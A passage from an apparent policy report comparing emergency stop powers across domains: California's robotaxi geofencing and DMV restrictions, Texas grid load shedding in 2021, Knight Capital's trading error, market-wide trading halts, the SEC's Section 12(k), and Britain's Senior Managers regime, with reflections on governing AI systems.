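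The Cruise taxi should have stayed where it was and the Waymo cars should have moved, so a fixed rule, whether to stop or to pull over, would have been wrong in one of the two cases. At least after the first few seconds, someone who can see the scene has to decide whether a car should stay or move.

AB 1777 therefore lets responders reach such a person quickly. In the text published by FindLaw, each company must run a dedicated emergency line whenever its cars are on public roads, and a remote human operator must answer within 30 seconds. An officer standing beside a car must be able to reach an operator just as quickly through a voice device in the car. The operator must be able to immobilise the car, move it as the officer directs, or let the officer move it. If a car has manual controls for this purpose, police and firefighters must have access to them and be trained to use them.

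An operator who answers the phone during a blackout also needs to be able to move the car, but the 30-second rule sets no time limit for that, and remote staff cannot always do it. The Verge Today's *In a pinch, Waymo relies on cops and firefighters* (2026), a copy of an item based on TechCrunch's reporting, describes a remote worker telling a 911 dispatcher that highway patrol had turned everyone around but that "our car is not able to turn around". The worker wanted officers to drive it away.

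According to Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, a later law, SB 1246, will require companies to provide technicians who can help at the scene and to tell local authorities where their cars are during a system-wide failure. Companies will face local penalties if a car blocks responders for more than 30 minutes in an emergency. These rules apply from 1 July 2028.

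### Closing an area

The new power that comes closest to an emergency stop is the *emergency geofencing message*, an instruction for driverless vehicles to leave or avoid a place because of an emergency. Any single "emergency response official" can send one without a senior officer's agreement. The term includes but isn't limited to dispatchers, police officers, firefighters and paramedics.

An official can send the message by any commonly available means of communication and can identify the place by address, junction or coordinates. The message must state how long the closure will last, based on a "reasonable assessment" of the emergency. Before first using the system, an official must notify the company, which then has 30 business days to supply whatever the official needs. A fire department that doesn't give notice until its first big fire could be without a working arrangement for about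 six weeks.

Within two minutes of receiving the message, the company must "issue direction to its fleet" to leave or avoid the area. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* uses nearly the same words. Some reports instead treat the two minutes as the deadline for the cars to leave. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* says fleets must exit within two minutes, and KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* describes clearing vehicles from the zone in that time.

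The difference matters to a crew planning where to put its hoses. Suppose a firefighter sends a message at 6.00 p.m. and the company instructs its cars at 6.02. A car half a mile from the boundary, moving at 10 miles an hour, leaves at 6.05. In gridlock it may still be there at 7.00, even though the company has met its two-minute duty. In a blackout the instruction could make things worse, because every departing car crosses more dark junctions and may request more help.

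The company may face penalties if its cars stay. The California DMV said in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) that cars already inside must exit and that violations could lead to permit restrictions or suspension, depending on the circumstances. That leaves the DMV to judge whether a car could reasonably have got out.

A closure ends when the stated time runs out, unless an official extends it. The DMV's original draft was stricter and would have kept driverless vehicles out until the agency that closed the area authorised them to return (California DMV, 2025). Commenters objected that this went beyond the statute, and the DMV agreed, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*.

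The legal objection was sound, but the draft probably had the better default. If a fire outlasts the estimate and a busy commander forgets to extend the closure, cars may return while crews are still working. Under the draft, a forgotten closure would only have kept driverless taxis off a few streets for too long. A company could voluntarily get most of the benefit by calling the dispatcher before it lets cars back in.

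The statute has few formal checks against misuse. The event must be sudden and unexpected and demand immediate action, and the closure must last only a reasonable time. But the statute sets no maximum length and requires no second approval, later ratification or public record. This is defensible for a short closure, because other traffic can still use the street, so a mistake does little harm, and waiting several minutes for a second official could do more. It is harder to defend for a closure that lasts days, or one that an officer orders to keep the cars' cameras away from an arrest. A city could require a supervisor to confirm any closure longer than a few hours and publish a log of all closures.

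Forged messages are another risk, because the company has two minutes to decide whether a caller is a dispatcher. The company and dispatchers should agree on a call-back number or code during the 30-day set-up period. Cities should also route messages through one dispatch centre at large incidents. Otherwise the police may close a street just after the fire department has told the cars to leave by it, and the statute has no rule for conflicting instructions.

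### Since July

Press coverage up to mid-November 2026 doesn't appear to mention any use of an emergency geofencing message, but this is only weak evidence that nobody has sent one. Companies must report collisions, immobilised cars, system failures and mileage to the DMV, but not these messages, so a dispatcher could have sent one without the public hearing of it.

San Francisco has closed areas to robotaxis for planned events, which the statute doesn't cover because it applies only to unexpected ones. During Fleet Week in October, the city's transport agency kept robotaxis out of much of the northern waterfront from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m. for three days, while ordinary taxis could still enter. The published account doesn't give the legal basis for the closure, and the companies may have agreed to it.

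The Fourth of July in San Francisco showed that a geofence can fail. More than 100,000 people went to the waterfront for the fireworks, three days after AB 1777 took effect. The city had planned a geofence, but CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* describes driverless cars stalling in traffic lanes and some running out of battery. Buses and tow trucks got stuck in the same jam, and some removals took three to four hours.

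Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked the state to make companies share live data with the city, adapt their service during emergencies, and show through testing that their cars can handle large events. Federal regulators were also losing patience. According to Entrepreneur's *Waymo has nearly 4000 cars on the road*, one wrote in a July letter that emergency scenes are not "edge cases", the industry's term for situations too unusual to plan for.

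### What the regulator can do afterwards

Emergency responders can clear a street for an evening, but only the state can restrict a driverless fleet. The table lists California's powers from quickest to slowest.

| Power | Who holds it | Speed | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop or move one car | Any emergency response official, through the company's staff | Staff answer within 30 seconds | Not specified |
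| Close an area | Any emergency response official | Company instructs its fleet within two minutes | At the stated time, unless an official extends it |
| Restrict a permit because of an imminent hazard | DMV | Immediately | When the DMV is satisfied that the company has dealt with the fault |
| Suspend or revoke a permit | DMV | After 30 days' notice, or immediately on listed grounds | When the DMV is satisfied that the company has dealt with the fault |

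Restrictions can limit the number of cars or the areas, types of road, hours or weather in which they run. They can also require a person to be in the car again. The DMV's announcement adds limits on speed. An "imminent hazard" means a substantial likelihood of severe injury if the department waits to finish investigating, so the department can act on incomplete evidence.

A company can challenge an immediate order by asking for a hearing within five days, and the DMV must hold it within 21 days of the request. The order stays in force in the meantime. The hearing officer is the DMV's director or an employee the director chooses, so the DMV conducts the first review of its own order.

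On 11 November 2026 the California DMV barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on the state's freeways. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes the two events that prompted the ban. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it.

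The DMV acted within a week, but the problem was months old. Waymo had voluntarily stopped freeway rides in May, partly because of construction zones, and recalled 3,800 vehicles in June, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). It resumed in July. Because the pause was voluntary, the DMV had no restriction to lift, and Waymo could judge for itself whether its repair worked. This time, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

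Waymo points out that nobody was hurt on Route 101, and claims that its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that is right, a ban could do harm by moving passengers into more dangerous cars. But Waymo's California freeway service was only a year old, so an average across all its driving is weak evidence of how safely its cars handle freeway construction zones. Limiting the order to freeways was a sensible compromise, because the rest of the service could continue.

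California also makes it harder to expand a robotaxi service than to restrict one. Waymo needed approval from both the DMV and the state's utilities regulator to carry passengers in new areas. The California Public Utilities Commission (2026) gave its approval on 14 August, more than six months after Waymo applied. The DMV could impose the freeway ban alone. The effect resembles a rule that requires two approvals to start and one to stop, although the two agencies have separate legal duties and are not a control body.

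The rules may be changed or repealed. The law firm Covington notes that requirements such as the in-car voice device may intrude on the federal government's authority over vehicle design, and that federal and state politicians have promised to overturn the rules.

### What railways do differently

Railways have had much longer to learn how one stopped vehicle affects a network. Signals traditionally divide a line into sections that only one train may occupy at a time, so a stopped train holds up the one behind, which holds up the next. Trains can't steer around an obstruction, as cars sometimes can around a stalled taxi. In March 2018 a train stuck on an icy line near Lewisham, in south London, trapped several others for hours. Some passengers climbed down on to the track, so staff had to cut the electric current, which delayed everyone further.

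Even so, British railways let one person stop every train in an area. A driver or signaller can send an emergency radio call, and drivers who receive it must stop and wait for instructions. As with letting one person close a street, the justification is that a collision is much worse than a delay. But railways also plan for places where stopping is dangerous. If a train catches fire in a tunnel, the driver is usually advised to keep going, if possible, to a station or the open air, where people can get out and firefighters can reach the train.

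These practices predate current AI, and no driverless-taxi company appears to have adopted them as a set. A city could still borrow the idea of choosing stopping places in advance. It could agree with each company on car parks and wide streets where cars would wait in a blackout, and on routes they must keep clear for fire engines. The cars would then have somewhere to go when ordered to clear an area. They could also restart in stages, as trains do when railway signallers release them in turn. If 300 waiting cars all set off when the power returned, they might jam the same junctions again, so the company should release them a few streets at a time, starting with any cars blocking an emergency route.

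## Energy: cutting power to protect the grid

An electricity grid stores little energy, so supply has to match demand from second to second. Operators cannot pause it while they decide what to do, as a city can with driverless taxis. When supply falls too far short, an operator or an automatic system has to cut off some customers. Engineers designed the arrangements for doing this decades ago, for conventional automation rather than AI.

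North American power stations produce alternating current at 60 hertz (Hz, cycles per second), and the large generators on a connected grid turn in step. If customers draw more power than the stations supply, the difference comes from the generators' spinning energy, so they slow down and the frequency falls. Low frequency can damage generators, so protective switches called relays disconnect them. Each disconnection worsens the shortage, so a modest shortfall can black out the whole grid.

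Stations with spare capacity normally raise their output within seconds. If that isn't enough, *automatic load shedding* disconnects blocks of customers as the frequency falls to fixed thresholds. According to the official inquiry into the Texas blackouts, FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), relays in that state must cut at least 5 per cent of demand at 59.3 Hz, 15 per cent at 58.9 Hz and 25 per cent at 58.5 Hz. The relays typically act in half a second, faster than any person could, and are simple enough for engineers to know beforehand what each will do.

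### Who gives the order

Control-room staff try to act before the relays do. In North America, a *balancing authority* keeps supply and demand equal in its area, a *transmission operator* runs the high-voltage lines, and a *reliability coordinator* oversees a wider region. One organisation can hold several of these roles. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), a non-profit corporation that runs the grid for most of the state, is both balancing authority and reliability coordinator.

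The duty to obey comes from standards written by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). Under NERC's *Transmission Operations*, power stations and local utilities must follow the instructions of their transmission operator and balancing authority. They may refuse only if an instruction "cannot be physically implemented" or would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. *IRO-001-4 Reliability Coordination* applies the same duty and exceptions to the reliability coordinator's instructions.

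Disagreement is not a valid reason for a utility to refuse an order to cut power. If it thinks it has been told to cut more than its share, it must make the cut and complain later. It can refuse if a switch has jammed or if using the switch would endanger a repair crew, but it must report the problem so that the control room can seek the cut elsewhere. Logs and voice recordings are evidence of who ordered what. Britain's strategic coordinating groups, which can't give orders to their members, have nothing comparable.

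Officials make the collective decision earlier, when they approve the rules, so nobody has to debate during a crisis whether the control room has the authority to order a cut. NERC drafts the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which has up to five voting members, reviews them. FERC's *Order No. 817* (2015), for example, approved revisions to both the operating and the coordination standards. Once standards are approved, either NERC or FERC can enforce them, as FERC explains.

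Texas has its own rules on top of these. ERCOT decides how many megawatts (MW) to cut, local utilities choose the circuits, and the state's Public Utility Commission defines which customers are critical. Relays cut power automatically, without anyone's approval, but a utility can't reduce the total amount cut until ERCOT agrees. Until then, it can only rotate which customers are off.

### Forty minutes in Texas

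On the evening of 14 February 2021, with an Arctic front over the state, ERCOT recorded a record winter demand of 69,871 MW. Power stations then began to fail in large numbers, mainly because equipment froze or gas ran short. Soon after midnight, the grid's frequency began to fall. The table follows FERC and NERC's account of the early hours of 15 February.

| Time | Frequency | What happened |
|---|---|---|
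| 1:20 a.m. | 59.94 Hz | ERCOT ordered the first cut, of 1,000 MW. |
| 1:26 | 60.00 Hz | The frequency recovered, but more stations then failed. |
| 1:45 | 59.82 Hz | ERCOT ordered another 1,000 MW. |
| 1:50 | 59.50 Hz | ERCOT ordered another 3,000 MW. |
| 1:51 | Below 59.40 Hz | Nine-minute timers started on the relays that protect generators. |
| 1:54 | 59.304 Hz | The frequency reached its lowest point. |
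| 1:55 | 59.31 Hz, then above 59.40 Hz | ERCOT ordered another 3,500 MW, and the timers stopped. |
| 2:00 | Rising | ERCOT ordered another 2,000 MW, bringing the total to 10,500 MW. |
| 2:02 | Above 60.00 Hz | The immediate danger had passed. |

The frequency stayed below 59.4 Hz for four minutes and 23 seconds. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, about 17,000 MW of generation, more than a quarter of what was still running, could have disconnected, and ERCOT's entire grid might have blacked out.

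They also came within 0.004 Hz of the first automatic cut, and relays set close to that threshold disconnected 276 MW anyway. A full automatic cut might have saved the grid, but according to FERC and NERC, losing that much demand at once could also have made frequency or voltage overshoot and knocked out more generators. Only a detailed simulation could show how likely that was.

ERCOT's control room gave five orders in forty minutes without a vote. With the response times assumed earlier, a board needing three approvals from five members would have obtained them within nine minutes only about two-thirds of the time, and each order would have needed a new round of approvals. The inquiry's staff concluded that ERCOT and its neighbours were right to order the cuts.

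Joint decisions are possible when there is a little more time. On the evening of 16 February the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs a neighbouring grid, was short of power in its southern region. At 5:50 p.m. it asked the other grid operators in a joint agreement to let it raise the limit on north-to-south transfers from 3,000 to 3,700 MW. They studied the request and refused at 6:10 because the extra flow would have strained their own lines. At 6:40 MISO alone ordered a cut of 700 MW. The agreement let the other operators protect their own grids, and their refusal didn't delay the cut MISO then needed to make.

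### Who lost power

ERCOT's cuts lasted nearly three days and peaked at 20,000 MW on the evening of 15 February. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days, while temperatures stayed below freezing. At least 210 people died during the storm, and FERC and NERC link most of the deaths to the power cuts. People died of hypothermia, carbon monoxide poisoning, and medical conditions that the cold made worse.

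Utilities had planned to rotate the cuts so that nobody lost power for long, but they had designed those plans for far smaller cuts. They couldn't switch off circuits serving hospitals, police stations and other critical customers. ERCOT's rules also set aside circuits carrying a quarter of demand, to be cut automatically if the grid's frequency fell. So many of the remaining circuits had to be off at once that utilities often had no others to switch off in their place. Utilities also cut some of the reserved circuits, which left less protection against another fall in frequency.

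A home that happened to share a circuit with a hospital could keep its power while one a few streets away went cold. Utilities had in effect chosen between the two households earlier, when they drew up their lists of circuits, and no one in the control room made that choice.

More seriously, most of the gas production and processing sites that the inquiry surveyed weren't listed as critical, because a site was listed only if it had notified its utility. Cutting their power reduced the supply of gas to power stations, which reduced the supply of electricity. FERC and NERC couldn't establish how much gas was lost this way, since the storm also cut power to many sites. The danger was already known, as a federal inquiry after a cold spell in 2011 had recommended that grid companies review which gas facilities were critical.

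### Who answered for it

Within weeks, several ERCOT directors had resigned, the board had dismissed its chief executive, and all three members of the Public Utility Commission, which supervises ERCOT, had announced their resignations. A state law passed that year eliminated the ERCOT board seats held by power companies and other market participants. A committee of three, appointed by the governor, the lieutenant governor and the speaker of the Texas House, now selects eight directors. This arrangement is close to the one suggested earlier for a control body, in which elected politicians influence who serves but don't vote on operations. The change removes the industry's direct stake in decisions, but it also makes directors more dependent on the politicians who choose the committee.

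The federal inquiry gave the public a detailed account of what went wrong and recommended mandatory standards requiring power-station owners to protect equipment against cold, train staff every year and correct the causes of any freezing failure. FERC (2021) again stressed the need for stronger rules when it published the final report. But an inquiry can't make anyone carry out its recommendations. Community Impact (2021) quotes Rich Glick, then FERC's chairman, as saying that the recommendations from 2011 "were not acted on" and that he wouldn't let another report be ignored.

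Paperwork had concealed some of the neglect. Texas already required owners to declare each year that their stations had completed, or would complete, their winter preparations, and 96 per cent of those surveyed had done so before the storm. Yet several had reported unfinished work on 18 gas-fired units, some of it due as late as 23 December, and the inquiry found no sign of meaningful follow-up. The state later required each company's highest-ranking officer to sign the declaration, which gives the public a named person to hold responsible but doesn't verify that work such as insulating pipes has been done.

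People who sought compensation from ERCOT itself did much worse, because the Texas Supreme Court held in June 2023 that it has *sovereign immunity*, which largely protects government bodies from civil lawsuits. The ruling will probably free ERCOT from claims by thousands of Texans over deaths, injuries and damage unless their lawyers find another route, according to The Texas Tribune's *ERCOT can’t be sued over power grid failures during 2021 winter storm* (2023).

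The two cases before the court came from a utility and a group of investors, not from households. The Texas Supreme Court's *Case Summaries* (2023) explain that CPS Energy, San Antonio's city-owned utility, accused ERCOT of underpaying it to cover debts other companies had left after the storm. CPS had also sued over high wholesale prices, which cost it $1 billion, according to the San Antonio Report. Panda, the investor group, had relied on ERCOT forecasts of a severe electricity shortage when it built power stations. ERCOT later revised the forecasts to show a surplus, and Panda sued for fraud.

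ERCOT argued that it had no private interest and that the state controlled its bylaws and set its fee. Harriet O'Neill, representing CPS, replied that the legislature could have made ERCOT part of the government but never had, even after the storm (The Texas Tribune, *Texas Supreme Court will decide whether ERCOT should be immune from lawsuits*, 2023). All nine justices agreed that ERCOT was a governmental unit (Community Impact, 2023), but they split five to four on whether that gave it immunity. The majority favoured immunity, reasoning that it protects public money and prevents disruption to an essential service. The court also held that complaints like these belong exclusively before the Public Utility Commission.

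An appeals court had rejected this result in Panda's case. In an article hosted by Haynes Boone, the law firm that represented Panda, Justice Nowell objects that ERCOT would then answer only to the commission, however "intentional or egregious" its conduct. According to JD Supra, the Supreme Court's majority replied that the legislature was dealing with ERCOT's failings and was accountable to voters. JD Supra adds that the ruling would not bar CPS's constitutional claims. The four dissenters said the decision "undermines public trust" (Curriden, 2023, *Texas Supreme Court*).

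The majority's answer is reasonable for rules and appointments, since legislators did replace the board, but it is much weaker for a family whose relative froze. An election can't award that family damages or establish whether ERCOT was negligent, and the court's immunity ruling didn't decide the negligence question either. The public got an explanation, resignations and stricter rules, but no trial of ERCOT's conduct.

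### AI in the control room

Panda's claim may matter more for AI than the storm claims do, because grid operators already use AI for forecasting. Britain's operator, for example, uses it to forecast solar output. The 2023 ruling suggests that investors or power companies misled by an ERCOT forecast made with AI would have to take their complaint to the commission.

Automated advice on how to respond to a forecast is newer. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025) worked with grid companies in France and the Netherlands. In *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, they report that control-room engineers still have little automated help with decisions. When a line is close to overloading, engineers think of possible remedies, such as rerouting power or changing which stations run, and test them in a simulator. The paper proposes an AI assistant that would recommend remedies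 and leave the choice to the engineer.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues) describes GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool deployed in a transmission operator's control room. It gives engineers several options, with evidence for and against each, instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. This is meant to keep them from trusting the tool too much or too little. The design looks better than Seattle's single prompt to dispatchers, but an engineer with four minutes left may not have time to compare options.

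Examples of direct control by AI are harder to find. Sharma and Pursiainen only propose leaving millisecond balancing to machines, and the relays that cut customers off in Texas follow fixed thresholds. There is a good case for keeping those relays separate from any AI system. A relay that measures the grid's frequency directly will still work when a forecast is wrong or an advisory system has crashed, whereas a model trained to decide when to cut power might fail in the same unfamiliar weather as the forecast.

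NERC's operating standard places its duties on organisations and doesn't distinguish between instructions devised by an engineer and those suggested by software, so a grid company probably can't excuse a bad order by blaming the software. The standard also requires companies to let control-room operators approve planned outages and maintenance of their monitoring and control equipment. If an AI adviser counts as such equipment, which isn't clear in the standard, the operator on shift could refuse to let it be taken offline for an update during a storm.

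In December 2025 American and Australian cyber-security agencies, with partners in several other countries, issued guidance on AI in *operational technology*, the hardware and software that run physical processes such as power generation. The agencies advise owners to check that AI suits the task before adding it, keep testing it, maintain human oversight, and cover AI in their incident plans. The guidance isn't binding, so a control body that wanted these safeguards would have to write them into its own rules or a supplier's contract.

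Mussi and colleagues want their assistant to learn continuously from operators' feedback. Such a system would be hard to control under the ambulance board's charter, which requires approval for major updates, because daily learning can change it a great deal without any single major update. A control body could let a separate copy of the assistant learn and approve a new fixed version every few months. Engineers would wait longer for improvements, but they would know which version they were using.

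### What a board can settle before winter

Mussi and colleagues use a measure called the *Last Time To Decide*, which is the deadline minus the time an action takes to work. If a line will overheat and disconnect at 4:00 p.m., and changing a power station's output takes twenty minutes, someone has to decide by 3:40. A group also has to allow time to gather votes. An alarm at 3:10 leaves time to consult a second engineer, but if it sounds at 3:38, whoever is on shift has to decide. Grid companies' rules name a lead operator in advance for problems that involve several control rooms.

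The table applies this measure to this section's decisions. The division of work is a suggestion, and no AI control body appears to have been given these tasks on any grid.

| Decision | Time available | Who should make it |
|---|---|---|
| Which customers to protect, and how to rotate cuts | Months | Control body, with utilities and gas companies |
| Whether an AI adviser may go live, and whether it may ever act without confirmation | Months | Control body, within the regulator's rules |
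| Raising a limit shared with neighbouring grids | Tens of minutes | The grid operators concerned, jointly |
| Switching off an adviser that gives bad advice | Minutes or less | Any control-room operator |
| How much to cut while the frequency is falling | Minutes | Control-room operator |
| The first cut at 59.3 Hz | Half a second | Relays |

A board reviewing winter plans should ask which combinations of adverse conditions the plans leave out. Before the 2021 storm, ERCOT's worst published case combined extreme demand and extreme power station failures with ordinary wind, and showed a surplus of 1,352 MW. FERC and NERC calculate that adding low wind would have turned this into a shortage of 3,927 MW. That would have been a useful warning, but the shortage was only a fifth of the load eventually cut. The board would also have needed to ask what would happen if the plans were badly wrong,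 and whether staff had practised for it. ERCOT had cancelled that winter's load-shedding drills because of the pandemic.

Deciding whom to protect involves a harder trade-off. Suppose a utility has to cut 28 per cent of demand, the highest share ordered on 15 and 16 February. It keeps 25 per cent in reserve for the relays and protects another 30 per cent (an invented figure) as critical. The other 45 per cent take turns, so each of those circuits is off for 62 per cent of the time (28 ÷ 45), or about 15 hours a day. If the board protects another 10 per cent, the circuits still taking turns are each off for about 19 hours a day. The same plan would have to include a fairness rule like the one in the simulated shortage described earlier, because nobody can work one out while the frequency is falling.

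Gas plants may be an exception. Suppose they account for 2 per cent of demand, and protecting them keeps enough power stations running to reduce the cut from 28 to 24 per cent. The remaining circuits would then be off for a little over 13 hours a day instead of 15, so unprotected customers would also benefit. Engineers could estimate the real figures in the summer, but only if gas companies had told them which sites mattered.

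## Finance: halting automated trading and payments

Stock exchanges close every evening, so a market can stop for a while without the damage that an electricity grid failure causes. Payments are harder to stop because people need them at all hours to buy food and travel home. In trading, a firm can switch off its own software, an exchange can pause the whole market when prices fall far enough, and a public commission can order trading suspended. These powers predate today's AI agents, and regulators are still working out whether they could be used to contain such agents.

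### Knight Capital's router

Knight Capital, a New Jersey broker, sent share orders to exchanges through a software router that still contained a function the firm no longer used. IBTimes UK's *Knight Capital Fined for $460m NYSE Trading Glitch* reports that Knight had broken this function in 2005 by moving some code. In late July 2012, while preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme, the firm installed new code incorrectly, and orders for that programme triggered the old function. The router could then no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more.

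In the first 45 minutes of trading on 1 August 2012, Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212, according to UNSW Centre for Law, Markets and Regulation's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*. City AM's *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013) reports that the firm traded more than 397 million shares and ended up with several billion dollars of unwanted positions. The mistake cost it more than $460 million and pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

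That is about $10 million for each minute of trading. On the response times assumed earlier, a board needing three approvals from five members would have taken nearly eight minutes to order a stop, and the firm would have lost roughly $80 million in that time. The losses didn't build up that evenly, but a trading firm clearly has to let one person order a stop.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading, said that Knight had ignored error messages beforehand, according to MLex's *SEC fines Knight Capital $12 mln for 2012 trading violations* (2013). Finance Magnates' *A Costly Error* notes that Knight also lacked adequate written procedures for serious incidents. During the crisis, staff should have stopped the system before trying to repair it. Instead, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which spread the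 fault to those servers too.

The SEC's market-access rule, adopted in 2010, already required brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that catch erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. Knight was the first firm the SEC penalised under the rule, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, and it paid $12 million. Knight hadn't linked the account that received the faulty trades to automated controls on the firm's total exposure. The SEC also found that Knight's reviews had concentrated on listing existing controls and checking that they worked, with too little attention to how the router might malfunction. A control body could easily make the same mistake with AI software if it only checked whether existing safeguards were still switched on.

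European Union rules in force since 2018 require a firm that trades by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders on every exchange. Compliance staff must have access to it or be able, at any time, to contact someone who does, so the trading desk doesn't have sole control over it.

A kill function can't reverse completed trades. If Knight had used one after twenty minutes, it would still have owned everything the router had bought by then, and people would have had to decide how to sell it without driving prices down.

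### Pausing the whole market

When many firms' programs sell at once, one firm's switch can't stop the selling. American exchanges pause all share trading if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls far enough below its previous close. Under the rules in force in 2020, falls of 7 and 13 per cent each stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 per cent closed the market for the day. The 15-minute pauses didn't apply in the last 35 minutes of the trading day.

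Nobody votes on whether to pause trading, because officials approved the thresholds beforehand, as with the relays on the Texas grid. The exchanges also don't need to know who caused the fall in prices, which is a large advantage over a minister's kill switch if the cause is an unidentified AI agent.

The 7 per cent pause took effect on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as investors reacted to Covid. On three of those days the index closed lower than it had been when trading stopped. Nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without the pauses, so the lower closes don't show that the pauses failed. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the pauses had calmed the market and done no harm. Its members ran or used the system they were judging, but they also had the most detailed records.

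The main worry about halts is the *magnet effect*, which the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out in a theoretical model in 1994. Suppose the index is down 6 per cent and an investor plans to sell that afternoon. If she fears that a halt will stop her from selling, she sells now. When enough people do the same, the index's fall reaches 7 per cent and triggers the halt.

China's trading halts in January 2016 seem to have encouraged selling. The new system paused trading for 15 minutes after prices fell 5 per cent and closed the market for the day after they fell 7 per cent. On 7 January prices reached the first threshold within a quarter of an hour. When trading resumed, they reached the second within minutes, and the market closed. Regulators suspended the system that night. Because the two thresholds were so close together, anyone who still wanted to sell after the first pause had good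 reason to hurry.

Trading halts in single shares provide more cases to study. In a 1994 paper, Charles Lee, Mark Ready and Paul Seguin compared halts on the New York Stock Exchange with periods when prices had moved just as much but trading had continued. On the first full day after a halt, volatility was 50 to 115 per cent higher than after the matched periods. But the exchange often halted trading in a share because important news was coming, so the news may account for some of the difference.

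It is unclear from the evidence whether halts calm markets. I would still keep market-wide pauses for automated trading, because they give people time to find a fault and use their own firms' kill switches. But a pause doesn't repair a faulty AI agent, which will carry on selling if it is still connected when trading resumes fifteen minutes later.

### When the commission needs the President

The SEC can also order a stop to trading under *Section 12(k) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934*, which is unusual in requiring joint authorisation at the top of government. The table gives the limits from an older version of the section, labelled 1988. Congress has since allowed emergency orders to last up to 30 calendar days if the emergency continues.

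| Action | Longest duration | The President's part |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend trading in one security | 10 business days | None |
| Emergency order changing or suspending market rules | 10 business days, including extensions | Can end it |
| Suspend all trading on an exchange or elsewhere | 90 calendar days | Must tell the SEC that he does not disapprove, and can end it later |

To close the whole market, the commission must notify the President of its decision. The suspension takes effect only if the President replies that he does not disapprove, so trading continues if he says nothing.

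The SEC has up to five members, who decide by majority. On the figures used earlier for the invented board, three of five members would back a justified stop 86 per cent of the time. Requiring the President's agreement as well reduces that to 62 per cent, if he is as likely as a member to be reachable and right. It also cuts the chance of a wrongful stop from about one in 860 to one in 17,000 if he judges independently, but he probably wouldn't, since he would rely largely on what the commission told him.

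Closing every American exchange takes two authorities, but the President alone can end the closure. This reverses the ambulance board's rule, which makes stopping easier than restarting. The difference makes sense because closing the market is dangerous. A 90-day closure would prevent people from selling shares to pay for a house or a funeral, and could start a panic in markets that stayed open.

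The SEC doesn't appear to have ever used the 90-day power. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the exchanges chose to stay closed, and the SEC issued an emergency order relaxing some rules when they reopened. In 2008 it issued another emergency order banning short selling, a way of betting on a fall in price, in 799 financial companies. The exchanges can act faster than the SEC and the President together, so the joint power may matter mainly when an exchange refuses to close.

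A court can block an order under the section only after a hearing, and only if the order is unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. Judges consider what the commission knew when it acted, which protects officials from being judged in hindsight. Emergency orders also require a "major market disturbance", such as sudden price swings across the market. One firm's runaway software probably wouldn't qualify unless it moved the wider market.

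The SEC can suspend trading in a single security without an emergency if, in its opinion, the public interest and the protection of investors require it. In July 2026 two members of Congress asked the SEC to use this power whenever the government adds a Chinese company to certain national-security lists. Securities Lawyer 101's *Could the SEC Suspend Alibaba, Baidu, NIO and Other Chinese Military-Linked Stocks?* warns that even a temporary suspension can become "a practical death sentence for a stock". A control body could similarly come to use its stop powers to punish suppliers rather than deal with faults, unless its charter lists the permitted reasons.

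### One named manager

Britain's Senior Managers regime starts from the opposite principle, that a named individual should be responsible for each area of a firm. Parliament created it after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators had struggled to hold individual bankers responsible for committee decisions. Since 2016 each senior manager at a bank has had a written statement of responsibilities, and the regime now covers most financial firms. If a firm breaks the rules, regulators can penalise the manager in charge of the relevant area if they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

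A UK regulator has held an executive personally responsible for a computer failure, though it didn't involve AI. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new system, and many couldn't get into their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to supervise the system's supplier.

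Applying the regime to AI has been less straightforward. In a 2024 survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers, 84 per cent of firms had someone accountable for their AI framework, but most split accountability among three or more people or bodies (Lewis Silkin, *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI*, 2024). The House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of 2026 what level of assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm (Regulation Tomorrow, *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*). In October the FCA published its first examples of good and poor practice and repeated that senior managers are personally responsible for AI systems.

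A control body could weaken this regime by giving a manager an excuse. If five people voted to keep a faulty lending model running, the manager could argue that following the vote was a reasonable step. The arrangement could also be unfair to a manager who wanted to stop the model, lost the vote and then had to answer for the result.

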